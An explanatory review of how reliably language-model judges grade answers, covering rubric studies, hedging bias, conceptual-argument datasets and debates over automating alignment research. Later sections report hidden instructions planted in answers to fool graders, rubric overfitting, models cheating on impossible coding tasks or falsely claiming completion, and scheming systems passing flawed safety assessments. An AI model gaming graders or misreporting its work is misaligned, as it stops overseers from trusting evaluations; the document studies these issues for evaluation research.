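Suppose two graders mark the same 100 criteria. They both mark 85 as met and 5 as not met. They disagree about the other 10, of which each grader marks 5 as met. Each grader therefore marks 90 criteria as met, and the two agree on 90%. If each had placed those marks at random, both would have chosen "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of criteria and "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

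That reflects a real problem, even though the graders agree nine times out of ten. Of the ten criteria that one grader marked as not met, the other agreed on only about five, so the two would give quite different reports of where an answer fell short.

If each judge had marked half of the criteria as met and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappas from tests with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare.

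### How well judges agree

A judge can agree with itself, with other models or with people, but only agreement with people gives much reason to trust its marks. The table lists the three kinds of agreement separately. The legal figures come from a test of legal research described in *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), the review of legal grading cited earlier.

| Who is compared | Kind of answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
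| One model judge over five runs | Questions about code | 0.98 |
| Pairs of different model judges | Software engineering | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Model judges and human graders | Software engineering | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| A model judge and cancer doctors | Replies to patients | 0.53 |
| One cancer doctor and another | Replies to patients | 0.52 |
| Model judges and the majority of three attorneys | Legal research | 0.71 to 0.73 |
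| One attorney and another | Legal research | 0.64 |

Raghavendra and colleagues got the figure of 0.98 using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of criteria. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its marks are valid.

In the cancer study, the judge (GPT-5) agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other, which is a fair comparison. But agreement between two specialists using the same criteria was only 0.52, which shows that the rubric left a lot of room for interpretation.

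Nagl points out that the legal comparison favors the models, because a majority is a better standard than one attorney. Suppose every attorney is right about 90% of criteria and they err independently. Two attorneys would then agree on 82%, while the majority of three would be right 97% of the time. A model that was also right 90% of the time would agree with that majority on 88%, so it would seem better than the attorneys despite being equally accurate.

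#### Finer scales

Agreement falls when the judge has more labels to choose from. When Deng and colleagues moved from two labels to five, their judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and its kappa from 0.51 to 0.34. The five labels included "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so the judge had to identify the kind of error as well as its size. It often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct.

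The judge also ran ten times on each answer, and the answer went to a person unless enough of the runs agreed. At the strictest setting, accuracy with five labels rose from 59% to 64%, but enough runs agreed on only 54% of the answers.

The drop in agreement is a good but not decisive argument for yes-or-no criteria. Nagl notes that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. With only "met" and "not met", a half-right explanation gets the same mark as either a perfect one or a blank answer. He suggests giving each step of the expected answer a few yes-or-no requirements, which allows partial credit without asking the judge to choose a number.

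### Clearer rubrics and the same distance from people

If judges disagree because a rubric is unclear, rewriting the unclear parts should make them agree more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026 with five current model judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used news summaries, medical conversations and casual chat that people had already graded.

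1. They split each rubric into separate criteria, 75 in all.
2. The five judges marked a sample of answers, and Han and Kim found the criteria on which they disagreed most.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote 23 of those criteria. It saw the disputed answers and the judges' reasons, but no human grades.
4. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.
5. The judges graded new answers with each version of the rubric.

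In the table, Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. It works like kappa but allows more than two graders. The measure of agreement with people differs between the three sets, so those figures are comparable only within a row.

| Texts and comparison | Original rubric | Disputed criteria rewritten | Other criteria rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, among judges | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
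| Summaries, with experts | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical, among judges | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| Medical, with physicians | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chat, among judges | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Chat, with people | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

Rewriting the disputed criteria clearly made the judges agree more with each other about summaries, and rewriting the undisputed ones did not. But the judges came no closer to the experts. None of the changes in agreement with people was large enough to rule out chance. In all three sets, agreement with people was slightly higher when the model had rewritten the undisputed criteria than when it had rewritten the disputed ones.

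This is probably because rewriting a criterion means choosing one of its possible meanings. Suppose a criterion says that a summary should "focus on what matters". One judge checks whether the summary includes the main facts, and another checks whether it includes anything trivial. If an editor rewrites the criterion to fit the second reading, all five judges will look for trivia, even if the experts were checking for the main facts. Disagreement between judges can show which criterion is unclear but not what the experts meant by it, so Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria and a few human grades to decide how to fix them.

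A small improvement in agreement with the summary experts is still possible, since the range of plausible effects runs from −0.037 to +0.021. Only five of the 34 medical criteria changed, and they applied to 15% of the medical answers in the test. Three of the five judges came from the same company as the editor, which may have made the editor's rewrites easier for them to follow.

Judges in the study also scored one criterion backwards. A medical reply meets this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In an invented test, a user said that a clinic's directory listed "Desk Azure" as the place to collect a visit summary, and asked where to go. The bad reply asked which desk the directory listed. Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this broke the rule, then marked the criterion as met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna also passed the bad reply,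 without an explanation. A rubric author can avoid some of this confusion by writing "answers without asking for more information", so that "met" always describes something good.

#### Adding human grades

In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) turn a rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every answer, and require the judge to support its marks with evidence from the text. They then adjust the scores to match human grades on 200 examples.

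The measure of agreement is a weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. On a five-point scale, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. With GPT-4o grading student essays, the method reached 0.71, compared with 0.44 when the model just read the rubric and gave a score. But with a small Llama model grading summaries, it reached only 0.21, while a rival checklist method reached 0.26. The models used as judges are also at least a generation older than those in Han and Kim's experiment.

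### Long answers

Most tests of model judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which is built from texts that average about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. The paper compares model judges' verdicts with those of experts, mostly on which of two texts was better.

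Eight judges were tested with and without a rubric, and with and without reference material. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, agreed with the experts 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, while guessing between two texts would give about 50%. The scoring is strict, because a judge is counted as wrong if it rates two texts equally when the experts preferred one, refuses to answer, or reaches its length limit. Even so, agreement was far lower than on short answers.

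Rubrics helped with some kinds of text and hurt with others. The table averages the eight judges' results.

| Task | No rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Research reports, original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6% | 47.6% |

Criteria for a research report can list things for a judge to look for, but insight is much harder to turn into a list. A poor list may be worse than none if it draws the judge's attention to things the experts didn't care about.

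An answer can earn a high mark without answering the question. In one case, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst in a chemistry program, and the difficulty was that the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The reply was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the program's commands, a rival program and other general matters, but had only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

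The judges' accuracy fell as texts got longer in three of the six datasets, but not in creative writing, where some judges did better on the longest texts, so length alone doesn't explain their errors. The order of the texts also affected some judges' choices. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the stories in each pair, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier choice on 78.7% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%.

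### How judges treat hedges

A judge may also mark down an answer for admitting doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added openings such as "I'm not sure, but" to 2,000 answers to factual questions, leaving the answers themselves unchanged. Each judge had a reference answer to compare them with. The table shows how often judges accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | No hedge | With a hedge |
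|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

On a sample of 100 answers, hedges barely changed human graders' accuracy, which was 87.3% without them and 87.0% with them.

Llama-3-70B judged hedged answers only slightly more strictly in that test, but hedges affected its judgments much more when it chose between two answers. It chose GPT-4o's answers over those of GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%.

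Some hedges were strong enough that a judge could reasonably read them as declining to answer, such as one answer that began "I cannot provide a definitive answer" before naming an actor. That can't excuse the whole effect, since human graders handled the same kinds of phrases. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for judges in 2026. A developer can easily check a current judge by adding "I'm not sure, but" to answers it has already accepted.

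Rubrics can reduce the effect of a judge's bias toward answers that sound certain by scoring correctness and confidence separately. For example, one criterion can cover whether the answer names the right actor, and another whether its stated confidence was reasonable. Without that separation, training a model on a biased judge's scores would teach it to sound certain.

### The case for rubrics

The best argument for rubrics is that other people can check the marking. Nagl calls a method auditable if someone can examine the standard, how the grader applied it to each answer, and the final decision. A student who loses three points can ask which criterion they missed and argue that paragraph four meets it. If a judge says only that one essay is better than another, the student has no criterion to dispute.

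Rubrics tend to make graders agree more. In a German mock exam, graders without a point scheme gave the same script marks spread over 5.25 points on average, compared with 2.94 for graders who had one. When GPT-5 was given a grading scheme and a sample solution for two sets of German law exams, its agreement with human graders, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on one set and from 0.58 to 0.91 on the other. The scheme contributed more than the solution. But the sets were small, with 71 scripts in one and 16 in the other, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the humans.

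### The case against them

A rubric can reward only what its author thought of. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a model judge graded three model-written legal judgments. Although it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The model judge may have found most of the items on its list, but a judgment with a fundamental error should fail however many smaller merits it has.

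Rubric writers can include penalties for false statements, but they can't foresee them all. Zhao and colleagues therefore checked separately for false statements in the replies to cancer patients. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of 22 models, at 82.3%, yet it made factual errors more often than other GPT-family models such as GPT-4o, which had errors in only 6% of its replies. A reply can score well despite an error because it loses points only for what the criteria cover. If a rubric is worth 30 points, a reply that meets every criterion but contains an invented fact that none of them mentions scores 100%, while an accurate reply that leaves out two 5-point items scores 67%.

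Good answers that the rubric's author didn't expect can lose points too. Nagl gives the example of a legal problem in which question A, worth four points, determines whether question B, worth six, comes up. A student who soundly argues that it doesn't will never reach B. Marking them out of ten caps their score at 40%, but marking them out of four gives them full marks for less work. The rubric can specify a fair total only if its author anticipated this case.

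Comparing answers in pairs may rank them better than scoring them with rubrics. In one study, attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their rankings correlated with the intended order at 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs and at 0.15 when they used rubrics. However, the study's design favoured pairwise comparison, because the model had made each level better or worse in every respect at once, whereas real answers are often strong on one point and weak on another.

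#### Training on a rubric

These gaps matter more when a developer uses the rubric as a training reward. If a model can score well by mentioning every likely item, even when it misses the user's question, training would reinforce that habit. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the vocabulary of their rubrics, and ask developers not to train on the rubrics.

The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. In Nagl's earlier work, researchers tuned a model's instructions to score well with one strict judge of law exams, and the instructions ended up suited to that judge's habits. Instructions tuned to a lenient judge carried over better to other judges. Answers can also contain hidden instructions to the judge, which worked 56.9% of the time on average across several rubric-based graders. Deng and colleagues' judge resisted more than 90% of such attacks, but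 their attacks replaced the whole answer, leaving nothing else to reward.

Training on rubrics can also raise scores in the intended way. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on their automatic rubrics, and it scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, than when it was trained on the best competing rubrics. But HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, so a higher score could reflect better medical advice or a better sense of what medical rubrics reward. Distinguishing the two requires a measure that wasn't part of the reward, such as a count of false statements.

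## Questions that no outcome will settle

A developer who trains a model on medical rubrics can also check its answers by counting false statements. That check doesn't work for an answer to "Is it ever right to kill one person to save five?" because philosophers can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about the answer. Historians can disagree in the same way about whether the printing press caused the Reformation.

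*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls these questions conceptual. Nobody can realistically look up the true answer to a conceptual question, and there is no widely accepted method for working it out, but people can make progress by considering arguments. Many questions of strategy are also conceptual because they depend on what would have happened if somebody had chosen differently.

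Real problems often mix questions that have checkable answers with conceptual questions that don't. When people argue about voting systems, a mathematician can prove that a set of requirements is inconsistent, but no proof will settle the conceptual question of whether one of those requirements captures what we mean by "fair". A grader should first separate out the parts that have checkable answers.

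### Unsolved questions with checkable answers

A question can lack a known answer without being conceptual. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, but mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof.

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept popular ones that were at least two years old. Language models then discarded questions that seemed unclear, too easy or unsolvable in principle, and any without an objective, verifiable answer. Requiring a verifiable answer should remove conceptual questions. People chose the final 500 from the 7,685 that remained.

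Since there are no reference answers, Nie and colleagues use language models to screen each proposed answer before a human expert sees it.

1. A model guesses what question the answer was responding to and compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The standard version repeats each check three times and passes an answer only if every verdict is favourable. A vague answer should fail the first check, because it would fit many questions.

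The method was tested on 500 answers to very hard exam questions with known solutions. The reported percentages imply that 65 of the answers were correct. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked only whether each answer was correct, it accepted 445, of which 59 were correct. The strictest combination, which required both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to approve an answer at every stage, accepted 40, of which 16 were correct. Its verdicts were right 85.4% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 87% of the time, so the share of accepted answers that were correct is a better measure. That share rose from 13% to 40%.

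On the unsolved questions, the best model's answers passed the screen 15% of the time. Answers to 144 questions passed in total. Human experts were able to check 91 of these and found correct answers to 10, or 11%. That share is probably lower than in the exam test because fewer of the models' answers were correct to begin with. A common fault was citing references that don't exist. These results are from 2025, and newer models would probably solve more.

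The screen only has to reduce how much human experts read, because they can recognize a correct answer. But on a conceptual question, the experts would disagree about which answers were correct.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues address this problem by grading arguments. People who disagree about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, can often agree on whether an objection to it is good. One objection is that utilitarianism gives strange results when the amount of well-being is infinite. This objection is reasonable against someone who claims the theory always works, but nearly irrelevant against someone who claims only that it works in finite cases.

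The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset pairs short statements or longer essays, called positions, with critiques of them. Topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and the risks of AI. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false. |
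| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks. |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true. |
| Clarity | A careful reader can work out exactly what it means. |
| Dead weight | All of it is padding. |
| Single issue | It makes only one objection. |
| Overall | It refutes the position and is well written. |

Multiplying centrality by strength shows how much of the position the critique refutes. For example, somebody might argue that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is 75% likely because either one would make it true. Disproving X would lower the probability of Z to 50%, a reduction of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17.

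One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating". Another critique is that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

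The rubric also has rules against empty criticism. "The position does not justify its claims" should generally get zero for strength unless the critic says which claims and why. The objection that a policy "could have other downsides" should also get zero if the critic names none, because anyone who supports the policy already knows that. A complaint that an author ignores "nuanced complexities" adds nothing unless the critic names them. A critique of only safe, true statements can therefore score 1 for correctness and 0 for strength, a difference that a score based on truth alone would miss.

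Hedging doesn't change a critique's strength score, so "X is wrong" and "X may be wrong" score the same if the reasons are the same. If a position has two equally plausible meanings, a critique that refutes only one should score very low.

#### When the experts disagree

The experts rate each critique without seeing one another's scores. If two scores are far apart, the experts who gave them discuss why, and either can add a revised rating. The dataset includes both the original and revised ratings.

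To test this process, four experts rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the results. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself, not just because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the dimensions, each expert's ratings differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.17.

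Most of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, often because one rater had missed a possible reading of the text, but three stayed large. One concerned a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't limit people's freedom because nobody is actively restraining them. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The experts' overall ratings initially ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and after discussion the experts still disagreed about how convincing the comparison was.

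Experts with opposite views on a conclusion sometimes agreed closely about the strength of an argument for it, which is encouraging. But part of the final agreement is automatic, because each expert's own rating is included in the average. The experts also know each other and work on similar subjects, so they may share blind spots. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

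#### Different versions of the dataset

The LMCA dataset has grown, so published descriptions give different sizes. Cooper and colleagues' September 2025 paper describes 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

Researchers outside the project may also have fewer rated critiques to work with than the team does. According to the announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the team had more than 1,000 at that point but was willing to share only about 500.

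One person, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the larger version, and many have no second rating. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how much it agrees with her.

#### How well models do

The LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Even a perfect judge of arguments couldn't reach 100, because the experts' ratings contain random variation. The dataset's creators estimate that the highest realistic score is about 85, based on how closely the experts agreed with one another. A model that scored well above that might be predicting the raters' habits.

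Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is too generous. If a model added 0.3 to every expert rating, the correlation would still be perfect. Average squared error would catch this, but it rewards ratings that avoid the extremes. Suppose every critique deserves either 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, and 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8. In the 2025 tests, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every critique the average rating of just over 0.3.

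LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other two parts, at 20% each, are ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's views on conceptual questions are consistent, and DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, out of an estimated maximum of about 91. Since neither of the other parts can exceed 100, Claude Opus 5's LMCA score must be at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6, or 56. Cooper and colleagues say that the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling but could start to approach it in about a year.

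DTBench separates contested questions from checkable ones. Its 407 scored questions have correct answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. The test also includes questions about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which you can take a closed box alone or take a smaller prize as well. A nearly perfect predictor has put a large sum in the box only if it expects you to leave the smaller prize. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both. According to Epoch AI, DTBench records models' views on such questions but doesn't score them. A model that explains both sides perfectly could therefore get full marks whichever side it takes.

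### Training a judge on expert ratings

If experts can rate arguments, a developer can train a model to imitate their ratings and use it to judge many more arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to do this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model.

1. The model reads a position and a critique, and answers with a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning.
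2. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one.
3. Training moves those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating.

The bell curve prevents the model from matching an expert's 5 by giving equal probability to 1 and 9, which would work if only the average counted.

The main measure compares critiques of the same position in pairs. If an expert scored two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model ranks them in the opposite order, the error is 0.7, the difference between the expert's scores. Training reduced the average error on positions that weren't in the training set, in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

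Much of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. The table shows, for one of the five test sets, how often each version scored a critique 0.9 or higher when the expert had scored it 0.1 or lower.

| Author of the worthless critiques | Number | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

Lower scores overall can't be the whole explanation for the 0% in the last column. A judge that lowered every score by the same amount would also show 0% there, but its ranking wouldn't improve.

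The original model may have favoured the model-written critiques for their fluent, confident style. But LMCA includes some of those critiques because earlier model judges rated them highly or disagreed about them. This selection would make them harder to reject than a random sample, even for a judge with no bias towards machine-written prose. The percentages also correspond to only about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human-written ones.

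#### Rewriting and translation

Style could also have helped the trained model. In LMCA, most critiques written by models are weak, while almost all the long ones written by its creators are strong. A judge could learn to tell from the style who wrote a critique, and score well without following the argument.

The experiment tested this by rewording the critiques and translating them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage on the reworded versions, so it can't have just memorized phrases. On the translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five test sets. Longer training seems to help. The table shows the ranking error (lower is better) on the one division of the data that the researchers used for longer training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

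| Language | Original model | After 3 epochs | After 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

These tests are good evidence against the simplest explanation, since a Mandarin translation shares no words with the English original. They are much weaker evidence that the judge follows the reasoning, because the original model also rated a critique and its paraphrase almost identically, yet gave some worthless critiques 0.9 or more.

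Some superficial clues remain after rewording and translation. A generic objection is still generic in Mandarin, so a judge could learn to mark down generic objections without noticing when a specific one is mistaken. Pairs of critiques like the two about Aunt Dahlia would be a better test, because both are specific and clear, and they differ mainly in which premise they criticize.

The experiment also didn't train a model to write critiques that the judge would score highly. The researchers see this as a natural next step and expect that a model trained this way would find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The 0% in the table covers only critiques that weren't written to fool the judge.

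### How a safety assessment could be convincing and wrong

Mistakes in conceptual judgment could do serious harm in research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One plan is to have AI agents do more and more of this research, with each generation helping to establish whether the next is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail badly even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

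1. The research has to produce an accurate estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because letting a dangerous system loose to see what it does would be too risky. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply.
3. People make systematic mistakes in these judgments, and there are no clear criteria for correcting them.
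4. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that looks right to reviewers. The errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
5. Even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty, somebody has to combine them. If they share an assumption, they can all be misleading together.
6. Other sciences often discover their mistakes when later experiments fail. Here, the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.
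7. Developers could therefore be confident that a system is safe when it isn't, although nobody intended to mislead them.

An invented example shows how much the fifth step matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. Ten studies all find it safe. A safe system would always pass each study, and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so the chance that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten depend on a false assumption that makes any system pass. A scheming system would then pass all ten about 20% of the time, and the chance that this one is scheming is

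0.20 / (1 + 0.20) = 17%

The ten results are the same in both cases, but the estimates differ by a factor of about 170 because of a judgment about how the studies are related. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in Kohli's experiment, where nine model judges shared mistakes.

Human researchers also make undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI agents. Besides the training pressure in the fourth step, agents may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested. Copies of one model also share blind spots, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to read. Eventually, the arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

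#### Objections to the argument

The evidence for the third and fourth steps is indirect, because nobody can count errors that everyone has missed. Bowkis and colleagues cite reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. Those are errors that somebody caught, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. They expect that to change as the tasks get harder.

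The third step may also be too pessimistic about some judgments. The LMCA experts settled most of their large disagreements by discussing them, often because someone had overlooked a point. If many mistakes in alignment research are like this, careful review by several people would catch a lot of them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest structured discussion and adversarial review, but doubt that these will be enough. The LMCA results can't show whether they will be, because agreement among the experts doesn't mean they were right.

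The sixth step is also a matter of degree. Developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, which do less damage. But a method that works on a system whose errors people can see may fail on one whose errors they can't. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a favourable assessment that rests mainly on reviewers' approval. It doesn't show how often such an assessment would be wrong, and the paper gives no estimate.

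### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He divides alignment research into experimental work, which gets clear feedback, and conceptual work, which relies mainly on argument. Experimental work is easier for people to check, and he argues that progress on it can help them evaluate the conceptual work.

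Experiments can show which methods of checking catch errors, even though they can't show whether a conceptual argument is sound. Suppose experts plant mistakes in 100 research papers and give them to reviewers without saying where the mistakes are. If reviewers find 40% of the mistakes on their own and 80% after watching two AI systems debate each paper, that is a good reason to use debates on papers whose mistakes are unknown. Researchers can also test whether a model predicts the results of finished projects that are too recent for it to have learned about.

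Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, so the two sides agree on much of what to do next. Their paper also cites Carlsmith for the idea of studying how a model's training on one task carries over to others, so that developers could predict its behavior on tasks that nobody can score.

The main objection is that success on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't measure this directly if they have no way to score answers to questions without known answers. Planted mistakes are ones an expert thought of, but the most dangerous mistakes may be ones no expert would recognize. A debate method could find 80% of the planted mistakes and hardly any of those that experts wouldn't recognize.

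The limited evidence on whether skills carry over is mixed. In Cooper and colleagues' 2025 tests, letting models reason at length before rating a critique made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to reason mainly from mathematics and coding problems, and that the skill didn't extend to philosophy. In a small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the newer Opus 4.8 did better when it reasoned, with an error of 0.050 compared with 0.065 when it didn't.

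A defender of Carlsmith's view can reply that a method doesn't have to catch everything to be worth using. Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking a hard judgment into parts helps as long as people judge the parts better than the whole. For example, "Is this system safe?" could become a series of questions about whether each experiment resembles real use, whether the system could have known it was a test, and which studies share an assumption. Experts could still disagree about some of these questions, but they could say exactly which ones.

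Somebody then has to combine the answers. This is easy when the parts form a logical proof, but not when each part is a probability and the errors are related, as with the ten studies. Bowkis and colleagues note that debate and similar methods mostly assume this step is easy. They propose testing models on forecasts of related events, where the outcomes would show whether a model had combined the evidence well. Carlsmith favours this kind of experiment, but a model that does well on elections and interest rates might still misjudge how ten studies of another AI system are related.
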